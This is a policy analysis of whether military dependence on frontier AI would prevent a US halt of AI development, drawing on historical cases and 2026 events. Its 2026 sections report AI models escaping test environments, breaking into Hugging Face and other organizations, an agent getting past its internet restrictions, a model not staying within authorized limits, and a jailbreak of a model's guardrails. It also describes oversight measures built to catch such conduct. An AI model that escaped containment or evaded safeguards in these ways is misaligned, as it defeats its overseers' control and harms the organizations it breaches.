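In early June 2025 President Trump quarreled publicly with Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, and suggested canceling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would ground the spacecraft that carried astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat the same day. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the threat in a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, arguing that the government's dependence on Musk put national security at risk.

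Four people familiar with the order told Reuters that the White House had instructed the Pentagon and NASA to gather details of their SpaceX contracts so it would be ready to retaliate. The contracts were worth about $22 billion, more than 27 times the combined ceilings of the four AI contracts the Pentagon signed in June and July 2025. On June 9 a GSA official asked agencies to fill in "scorecards" listing each contract's value and whether another company could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025).

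Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reported that officials had decided most of SpaceX's contracts were essential to the Pentagon and NASA. All accounts of that conclusion rest on one Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources. Still, the scorecards were well suited to judging dependence, because they covered replacements as well as money.

In April 2025 the Pentagon had awarded $13.5 billion in launch contracts to SpaceX, United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin. But Fidelity's *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts* reported that SpaceX was expected to fly the vast majority of the first year's missions because it launched far more often than the other two.

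Eight months after the SpaceX review, the same president ordered the government to drop Anthropic. He had personal reasons to punish both companies, but other developers could supply language models, while nobody could quickly replace SpaceX's rockets. Of the cases here, these two are the best evidence that the lack of a substitute can protect a company. AI developers and launch companies may soon be harder to treat separately, because SpaceX has merged with xAI, and a future government that wanted to halt Grok would have to give the order to the company that launches its satellites.

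### Mistral: a champion with almost no military customers

France defended the AI company Mistral before the French armed forces had any reason to depend on it. The Paris startup was founded in the spring of 2023 and released its first model that September. Two months later, negotiators were trying to finish the AI Act, the EU's law regulating AI. France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. French officials said that strict rules would hurt European developers. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, also lobbied against strict rules.

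The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The deal reached in December 2023 put binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable, but it exempted many open models from some duties. President Macron then complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

The rules would not have stopped Mistral from training or selling models, so France was resisting regulation and not a halt. But a government may oppose binding rules to protect a company that is only a few months old, without years of military reliance on it. Hopes of economic growth and a wish not to depend on American suppliers can be enough. This weakens one version of the argument about the Pentagon, because if Washington protected its frontier developers from a pause, the contracts might have little to do with it.

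### Biological weapons: giving up what the military hardly needed

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defenses against them, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The government destroyed its stockpile over the next few years, and in 1972 it signed a treaty banning the weapons. The Soviet Union also signed but secretly expanded its own program.

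The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of attacking with germ weapons, but other advisers thought the weapons had little military value. Germs take days to make people ill, and wind and weather make their effects hard to predict. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and giving up germ weapons might discourage poorer countries from seeking a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

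The same announcement treated chemical weapons differently. Nixon promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first but kept the stockpile for retaliation. His administration excluded from the promise tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using every day in Vietnam. He gave up only biological weapons, which his forces had never relied on. This pattern fits the worry that weapons are harder to give up once a military relies on them.

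In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, give military value a central role in explaining arms control, which they argue succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. A limit is more desirable when countries see the weapon as especially horrible or when it has little military value. It is more feasible when the line is clear, countries can check one another's compliance, and few of them have to agree. Germ weapons were horrible and of doubtful use, which made a limit desirable, but the Soviet program shows how badly verification failed.

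On this account, frontier AI is hard to restrict. Military leaders expect it to be very useful, it doesn't inspire the disgust that germ warfare does, and it has so many uses that a total ban on military AI looks unlikely. Narrower limits have a better chance. For example, a ban on training above a set amount of computing power would give inspectors a clearer standard than a ban on "dangerous" models.

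Officials can value a weapon for what they think it could do, even if they would lose nothing by giving it up today. They may therefore resist a pause in AI training even if they rely on no current model, just as they would have defended germ weapons if they had expected those weapons to win wars.

### What separates the cases

Because these seven cases were hand-picked, they can't show how often military reliance prevents a halt. They include only attempted halts that left a documented dispute, so they leave out any industry so important to the armed forces that nobody dares to propose stopping it. The list may therefore understate the effect of reliance. It may also overstate it, because a defense official's failed objection attracts less attention than a successful one.

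| Case | What would have stopped | Military reliance | What officials did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, 1949–56 | AT&T's ownership of its equipment maker | High | Defense secretaries asked for a delay, then a settlement | Bell stayed whole |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The weapons program | Low | President ended it over military objections | Program ended |
| Bell, 1974–84 | AT&T's ownership of local phone companies | Very high | Defense secretary asked for the suit to be dropped | Bell broke up; service continued |
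| Iridium, 2000 | The satellite network | Modest | Pentagon signed a contract | Network survived |
| BlackBerry, 2005–06 | Most US service | Wide, mainly for email | Justice Department asked for an exemption | Companies settled |
| Mistral, 2023 | Nothing; the law would have added duties | Almost none | France opposed binding rules | Binding rules with exceptions |
| SpaceX, 2025 | Government contracts | Very high | Officials reviewed the contracts | Officials found most essential |

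Whether the military had a substitute predicts the outcome of these cases somewhat better than how heavily it relied on the company or weapon. Iridium and SpaceX had no good substitute, and officials kept both. Nixon gave up biological weapons, for which the nuclear arsenal was a substitute. The level of reliance predicts the outcome poorly. The Pentagon relied heavily on Bell during both antitrust suits, and the company survived one and was broken up in the other. Iridium survived with only modest military use. The Bell suits fit the substitute pattern less neatly, because the breakup changed only who owned the network, so the Pentagon didn't immediately need a substitute.

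Time to prepare can partly make up for the lack of a substitute. AT&T and the Pentagon had nearly two years before the breakup took effect, and the Justice Department asked for only 90 days to prepare for a BlackBerry shutdown. A proposal to halt AI would face less resistance if it gave the armed forces a fixed period to return to older methods than if it required them to stop overnight. That delay would not be possible if the danger were immediate.

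Exemptions also lower resistance to a halt, but they have greater drawbacks in AI than they did elsewhere. Exempting government workers from a patent injunction left the patent holder with most of what it wanted. Nixon's exclusion of tear gas and herbicides allowed their use in Vietnam to continue. An exemption for classified AI would protect the users who rely on AI most and leave the government to judge the risk of its own models in secret.

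Political will is the hardest of these conditions to measure, and it may seem to explain an outcome only in hindsight. The Bell cases show it most clearly because the officials changed while the company and the reason for objecting hardly did. Defense secretaries objected in 1952, 1953 and 1981. The Justice Department refused the first request, went along with the second and rejected the third. Ronald Reagan had campaigned on a stronger military, but in 1981 he let the Justice Department's 1974 suit continue even though his own Pentagon had predicted lethal damage. The expected benefit, a more competitive telephone industry, was much smaller than avoiding a catastrophe. But the case for it had been tested in years of litigation, and the officials who believed in it had the authority to act. Supporters of an AI halt would need both a danger that officials accept as real and someone in office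 willing to overrule the Pentagon.

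## How the US government responded to pauses and calls for slower AI in 2026

The government or the developers themselves halted parts of frontier AI several times in 2026. These halts show the government's attitude more directly than old disputes over telephones or satellites do. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. In August and September, OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their own work after their models broke into other organizations' computers. Employees and executives at both companies also called for slower development, and President Trump replied that the country would not slow down.

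| When | Who decided | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12–30 | Commerce Department | Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic then disabled both for everyone | Department lifted the controls |
| Late June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Wide release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI began with approved partners |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Largest run restarted August 28 |
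| Announced August 31 | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Training pause lasted several weeks |
| By September 25 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and some use of its most capable models | To resume once OpenAI trusts new safeguards |
| Reported September 28 | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

### Why the government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5

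Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra guardrails, had been public for three days when Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the order, a private letter, required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, used either model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order also covered its own foreign employees, and that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models kept running.

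Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's guardrails. It said the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified Amazon as the partner that had reported the jailbreak. The government believed the jailbreak gave users Mythos-level abilities.

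The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, which relied on two unnamed White House officials, reported other complaints. One official said the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it. The official said Anthropic took days to name them, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications company the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access. After Amazon's warning, officials asked President Trump to authorize export controls.

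A person close to Anthropic told the Post that the company had not withheld a partner's name and that the administration first threatened export controls on June 12 itself. One official also accused Anthropic of not complying with a voluntary testing program. But Trump had ordered that program only ten days earlier, and officials had 60 days to decide how to choose the models it would cover.

On either account, officials worried mainly about who could use the models for hacking, and much less about losing control of the AI itself. Although rivalry with other countries is usually a reason not to halt AI, in June it was a reason to do so, because leaving the models available might have given China a better hacking tool.

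### What the spy agencies wanted, and what they lost

One unnamed official told the Post that people at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency pushed for the export controls, while others in the administration urged caution. If that is right, officials from the agencies with the most obvious military and intelligence uses for the models argued for the halt, the opposite of what the lock-in argument predicts. But the claim rests on that one source, and the Post gave no reasons for the agencies' position.

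The National Security Agency had good evidence that Mythos was dangerous. On June 11 Senator Mark Warner described a briefing from General Joshua Rudd, the agency's head, about an authorized test in which Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that some people online mistook the test for a real break-in, and that the agency has made no official statement about it.

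It was also using the model. A week before the order, Small Wars Journal (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to apply Mythos to intelligence work. It was unclear whether the agency was using the model in offensive operations.

The agency then lost some of that access because of the halt. According to Defense One (2026), an official said the agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, could no longer use Mythos. They had received access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for selected organizations. The New York Times later reported details of the loss.

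Officials who pushed for the controls may not have expected their own agencies to lose access to Mythos. The order restricted foreign nationals, and an American red team could have kept using the model if Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality. The episode therefore shows that defense and intelligence officials would restrict a model they found useful, but it is weaker evidence that they would knowingly give it up.

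Government users were also among the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a restricted group of government departments and private firms use it again, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*. It is unclear whether the red teams were in that group. If they were, they went without the model for about two weeks, too short a time for their older skills to matter much. The freeze did not cover Anthropic's other models, so it gave nobody a reason to remove the Claude models then still running on Pentagon networks.

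Lutnick released the models after Anthropic promised to "proactively deter and address" their security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. He said the review had helped to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". While the controls were in place, investors and technology executives warned that the halt was giving Chinese developers time to catch up. That worry may have given the administration a reason to keep the halt short, but the published reasons for ending it were about safeguards.

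The administration told the Post it had no intention of moving against other companies' products or Anthropic's other products. The June order was therefore a deployment halt aimed at one supplier, the kind the Pentagon should find easiest to accept. It also depended partly on officials' view of Anthropic. Trump said on June 21, after meeting Dario Amodei at the G7 summit, that he no longer considered Amodei a national security threat.

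### The pauses that companies chose

In July OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their restricted environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. The companies were offering ideas in order to keep their federal contracts. In this case the contracts seem to have given the companies a reason to cooperate on safety, which fits the view that close ties make control easier.

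On August 18 OpenAI said it had suspended for two weeks some reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's own models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. On August 31 the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

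The broadest pause came in September, when OpenAI said it would suspend "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, and tool use lets it act through other software. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI acted after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Three days after news of the pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

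These were mostly development halts at single companies, and unlike in the 2023 proposal, rivals kept training. They were not aimed at models already installed on military networks, although the phrase "inference with tool-use" is so broad that outsiders can't tell which uses it covered. Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra may have kept the Pentagon from receiving the model, but the Pentagon's 30-day goal did not apply because there was no public release.

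A developer doesn't need the Pentagon's permission to pause its own training, so defense officials had no formal decision to make. They could have objected in private, or threatened to use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth did with Anthropic in February. The Pentagon's public silence about a company's pause therefore doesn't mean it approved. Officials may have thought the pause wise, expected it to be short, or complained privately.

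### The White House on calls to slow down

In July, before most of these pauses, more than 1,300 of the companies' employees signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They did not call for an immediate stop, but asked the government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance mechanisms for managing the pace of AI development as it becomes more automated.

MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill that Whitesides said responded to the statement. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, and could ask developers to estimate how much work those systems do without human review. Harrigan's office stressed that companies' participation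 would remain voluntary. The bill would not give officials any power to slow AI's self-improvement.

Amodei asked for more on September 12. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI developers, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He committed Anthropic to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. By September 14, Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, saying, according to Axios, that the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On September 26, shortly after OpenAI's broadest pause, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on September 29 he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

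On the same day as that vow, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Financial Express' *Trump renames AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, the companies agreed to four layers of checks:

- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
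- An internal team that tests those controls and sees that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board that oversees all of this.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and acknowledged that it was not legally enforceable. As reported, none of its four layers obliges a company to stop training when a check fails. If an outside evaluator found a model breaking into other computers, the evaluator could tell the board committee. The company would have promised to fix the problem, but would decide for itself whether that required a pause. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

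An executive order Trump signed the same day has little bearing on a halt. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government communications.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, could matter more. It coordinates federal AI policy, and Gizmodo reported that Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes the Force's purpose as ensuring "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027. As intelligence chief, Clayton sees evidence of danger that others don't, so he could recommend a halt with authority, but Trump has told him to protect an American lead.

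After a summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25 that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Beijing calls this the China-US AI dialogue. The channel would let each side warn the other about an escaped model, which is useful but doesn't limit anyone's training. It might still make a later agreement to pause easier.

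The administration used compulsory power in June but relied on voluntary promises in September, even though by then there was more serious evidence that models could escape control. The June order dealt with access by foreigners, which export law arguably covers, though legal experts questioned even that use. Officials would have had more trouble finding a law that let them stop a training run on safety grounds.

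### Proposals in Congress

The main bill on frontier AI in 2026 began as the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released on June 4. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and required large developers to report serious safety incidents. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop frontier models.

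The sponsors split up the draft so it would not have to pass through as many as eight committees at once. They introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers' duties would depend on their size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. The government would license competing organizations to verify that companies had reduced catastrophic risk enough, and could revoke the license of any organization that did this poorly.

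The original bill gave officials little power to act early. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports independent verification and welcomed the bill, wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards sooner, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A power that applies only at that point would be hard to use well, because officials would have to agree that disaster was close, probably with incomplete evidence, and the armed forces might already be using the model by then.

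After the Hugging Face break-in in the summer, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for strengthening the bill with new language on containing AI systems, and for a committee session in September to amend it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But the bill was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

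By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These changes would give officials a better view of the work a development halt would target, but would not by themselves let anyone order a halt.

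Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, made the clearest proposal for such a power. Its plan would let the government halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks but, as Lau and colleagues summarize it, does not mention a pause in training. If Congress adopted the plan, the military would have to decide whether to ask for an exemption, and that decision would show more about its dependence on AI than anything officials said in 2026.

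The annual defense authorization bill was the most likely to pass before the end of the year. Lawmakers in both parties were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the bill, with support from House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. The ban could weaken the argument that China would overtake a country that paused, because Chinese developers would have fewer chips to train with. It could also make Beijing less willing to join a pause, if Chinese leaders saw the ban as a way to preserve an American lead.

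Democrats will take control of these bills in January, when they will hold at least 259 seats in the House against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Party leaders have not agreed on how to use their majorities. Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

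A law that gave officials power to halt AI would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. If every member voted, the 259 House Democrats would need 31 Republicans to reach 290, and the 56 Senate Democrats would need 11 more votes to reach 67. Senate Democrats would need four more votes just to end a filibuster. Investigations are easier because a majority can subpoena witnesses without the president's agreement. Democrats could ask defense officials under oath which missions would fail without frontier models.

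### The reasons officials gave

The reason officials and lawmakers gave most often was leadership over rivals. Lutnick gave it as his reason for letting Fable 5 back on the market, and Trump made it the purpose of the Super Intelligence Force. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsored the June draft, warned against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different sets of state laws. Obernolte also wanted the United States to remain "the global leader in AI", but he was defending a bill that would impose audits. So you can't tell from a politician's appeal to American leadership whether they oppose a particular restriction.

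Economic reasons were less prominent, and they usually supported building more. At the September signing, Trump backed the rapid expansion of data centers and promised the companies would make "massive contributions to communities", according to Hindustan Times' *‘President of the Unites States’*. Trahan made an economic argument about how to regulate when she proposed new duties for developers, saying her draft would address the dangers of AI "without smothering American innovation".

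Trump's own answer to calls for caution was closest to distrust of regulation. He treated government rules as the problem in his remarks about a strong president and about never stifling AI, and Vance's preference for working with companies fits the same view. Someone with this view might oppose a mandatory pause even if China had agreed to one, so an international agreement would not remove this obstacle.

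None of these officials said that the United States must reject a pause because its armed forces could no longer work without the models. Trump came closest in his June memorandum, when he demanded a supply that nobody could cut off in a conflict, but he did not present this as a reason to keep training more powerful models.

Officials might rely on AI more than they admit, because saying publicly that a targeting system would fail without ChatGPT would also reveal that weakness to Iran and China. A few statements are therefore weak evidence that dependence played no part. When a real model was at stake in the June suspension, the defense and intelligence agencies reportedly wanted stricter controls. But the restrictions were on foreigners, and the company's response lasted less than three weeks.

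Staying ahead of China also doesn't fully explain the administration's behavior, because a government that cared only about keeping its lead would have had little reason to approve sales of AI chips to Chinese companies. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are useful for training AI, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China.

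The government's treatment of Nvidia in November suggests another motive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a woman whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. Eleven days later the board brought him back, after pressure from Trump and Vance. Huang had cultivated a close relationship with the president, so the intervention may have been a personal favor, but it also looks like the way a government treats a national champion. Nvidia is one of the eight companies cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks, but nothing in the reports suggests that the military asked for his return.

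On the public record, officials opposed slowing AI because they wanted the US to stay ahead and disliked regulation. They did not cite military dependence on it. This is what one would expect if the contracts are mostly a symptom of rivalry, but also if dependence were still growing, because the pauses of 2026 mostly interrupted training. They left the Pentagon's installed models in place, so defense officials had little need to defend them.

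## Which public measures would show that a halt is getting harder

By December 2026 no official had publicly refused a pause on the grounds that the armed forces couldn't work without the models. Such a refusal would come only after units already relied on them. Measures that would change sooner include spending, suppliers, contract terms and the work that staff can no longer do by hand. Outsiders can follow most of these at least roughly, but they know least about the last, which matters most.

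### Spending, suppliers and replacement time

The amount the Pentagon obligates to frontier developers each year from its ordinary budget measures lasting commitment, because Congress has to renew that money. Contract notices list the obligations on each award, and the Pentagon's yearly budget documents list its requests. Total AI spending is a poor substitute. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found that federal AI spending was rising sharply and centered on the Defense Department, but judged that the government was still experimenting. Obligations also understate the Pentagon's dependence on software that costs little but is hard to do without. A shift from research accounts to operating accounts would be stronger evidence that a halt is getting harder than a rise in the total, because operating money pays for what units use every day.

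Counting the suppliers on classified networks looks easier than it is. Headlines about the May 2026 agreements gave six, seven and eight companies (PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* is the one with seven), and several of those mainly sell chips or cloud services. The number of frontier developers is more useful, but it can still mislead if staff do nearly all their work with one of them. Economists who study market concentration correct for this with an "effective number":

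N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one developer's share of the classified work done with frontier models. If three developers have equal shares, N is 3. If the shares are 90, 5 and 5 percent, N is about 1.2, so the Pentagon is nearly as exposed as if it had one supplier. In July 2025 it had contracts with four developers, but its classified work ran almost entirely on Claude, so N was close to 1. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since told CDAO to measure how much people use each AI system, so officials should be able to calculate N, but the public can't. N also doesn't account for shared weak points, such as three models that all reach analysts through Palantir's software.

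The public can see how long it takes to replace a supplier only when the Pentagon replaces one. The only example so far is Anthropic's removal, which took a little over seven months. That figure comes from court declarations, officials' remarks and reporters' questions. Claude kept running during that time, but a sudden shutdown would interrupt the work for the same seven months.

### Work with no fallback

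The most direct measure of reliance on AI itself is the number of military functions with no working fallback, meaning that staff could not do them in the time available without a frontier model. Nobody publishes this number. Officials may not know it either, because finding out requires a unit to turn the model off during an exercise and record what stops.

In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) told lawmakers that the Pentagon had not publicly outlined the full range of uses for these models, so it quoted examples from the supplier, Anthropic. These were intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The old methods may still work well for any of these uses, so the list alone doesn't show that a halt is getting harder.

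Auditors could test fallbacks for working without AI, but their current work covers how the Pentagon manages AI. In 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, opened an evaluation to check on unfinished AI recommendations, including some from a 2024 review of how CDAO governs and buys AI. Until someone tests the fallbacks, the best substitutes are accounts of exercises that units ran without AI and of outages that interrupted real work.

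### Contract rules, legal powers and official statements

Rules that require the newest model matter mostly for a pause in training. Readers can find them in strategy memos, requests for bids and contracts made public through lawsuits. The weakest form is a goal, like the 30-day one Hegseth set in January 2026. A stronger form makes speed a criterion for winning contracts, as he also did. The strongest would be a contract clause requiring a developer to deliver a model it has not yet trained, because a developer that paused might then be in breach. These rules do not show what planners privately expect of next year's model.

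One measure is whether the government uses the Defense Production Act or a similar power to compel a developer to keep providing a model. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February but never invoked it. The public knows about the threat because Anthropic refused, sued and described the meeting in court. A company that gave in would have had little reason to tell anyone, so the public record probably leaves out threats that worked.

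Official statements in hearings, speeches and court filings are the easiest measure to collect but among the hardest to interpret. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said during the Iran war that AI tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. He described an advantage but did not claim that his staff would fail without it. A statement that a pause would harm operations should carry weight if it names the mission, what would be lost and for how long.

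An official's statement that the Pentagon depends on an AI developer is weaker evidence if the developer drafted it. In 1953 a defense secretary warned the attorney general against splitting up the Bell System in words that AT&T had drafted for him. Officials seeking funding also have a reason to overstate dependence, and they probably make some of their frankest statements in closed hearings.

### What the spending records leave out

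Prototype agreements like the one OpenAI signed, which are a type of "other transaction" agreement, are largely missing from USAspending, the government's public spending site. *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026), GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, identified $77.5 billion in other transaction agreements from fiscal 2021 through 2025 that the Pentagon reported on SAM, a separate federal contracting site, but not on USAspending. GAO had earlier counted $62.9 billion for the first four of those years, which implies about $14.6 billion for 2025. If the 2025 total was close to 2024's, about $18 billion, the Pentagon left out most of that year's agreements by value. A reader who searches USAspending for the developers' contracts could wrongly conclude that some don't exist.

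This is because the 2006 act that required the site neither includes these agreements in its list of federal awards nor excludes them. Officials at the White House Office of Management and Budget told GAO that agencies should report an agreement according to the type of funding it most resembles. Treasury officials thought agencies should not report them there at all. GAO suggested in 2023 that Congress settle the matter, and was still suggesting it in March 2026. The *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025*, a House bill from Representative Moore of Alabama, would add the agreements to the list.

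SAM and the procurement database behind it do not always name the company that does the work. About half of the Pentagon's prototype money from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, groups of companies that a management organization runs on the government's behalf. One such organization, Advanced Technology International, appears in the data as the recipient of $15.5 billion, most of which it passed on to others. GAO checked 2,431 records of consortium projects and found that 395 of them, or 16 percent, named the manager instead of the company doing the work. The four 2025 contracts avoid this problem because they went directly to the developers or their affiliates, but it could affect later AI work that a developer does as a consortium member.

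Money that a developer receives through a prime contractor such as Palantir is even harder to find. Prime contractors are supposed to report what they pay subcontractors, but GAO found gaps and errors in those reports. It estimated that about 70 percent of one group of small-business research awards involved a subcontractor or consultant, but found subcontract information for only 10 percent of those it reviewed. It also found a recorded payment of $1 quintillion and five others that each exceeded annual US GDP. Those awards and grants did not involve Palantir, but readers can't rely on the same reporting system to learn what Palantir pays for the models inside Maven, and a general software license might not count as a subcontract.

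As of May 2025, the General Services Administration had no plan or timeline for modernizing the main procurement database, according to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency*.

Public spending data leave out classified budgets. Contracts for the most sensitive networks don't have to appear in any public database, and neither do the intelligence agencies' purchases. The users who would find a shutdown hardest are concentrated on those networks, so the public data underrepresent them and overrepresent office work.

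### The Pentagon's exemption from AI inventories

Civilian agencies have to publish what they use AI for, but the Pentagon does not have to. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence community to submit an inventory by December 22, 2025. According to Government Executive (2026), 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses, about double the 1,757 reported the year before.

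The inventory would have shown more about how the military relies on AI. Agencies must list AI built into other products and AI developed by another company, so the Pentagon would have had to include Claude inside Palantir's software. They must also list uses they have retired, which would show how far a removal had progressed. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) attributed the exemption to the Advancing American AI Act and said the department remained committed to transparency.

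The Pentagon has also tried to inventory its own AI work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the inventory left out classified activities, which officials promised to add later. GAO has since closed its recommendation on the inventory because the Pentagon produced a roadmap for it. The roadmap doesn't show that the inventory is complete, and outsiders couldn't use the inventory's contents unless Congress demanded them.

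### What the Senate bill would reveal

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) would produce more reporting, most of it from companies. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that hold or are bidding for Pentagon AI contracts totaling at least $100 million, if they spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. The last condition would probably cover Palantir.

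Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, lists what those companies would have to tell the Pentagon:

- their security practices, and who has access to model weights, the files that make up a trained model
- break-ins, theft and sabotage
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted on its own without prompting

Companies would certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behavior after finding it to be material.

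The bill's requirements for the Pentagon are much lighter. The Pentagon would have to write the rules within 180 days, alert the armed services committees within seven days of receiving an urgent notice, and report to Congress within a year. As described, the bill would not require it to disclose how many people use each model, what it pays, how long replacing a model would take, or which work has no fallback.

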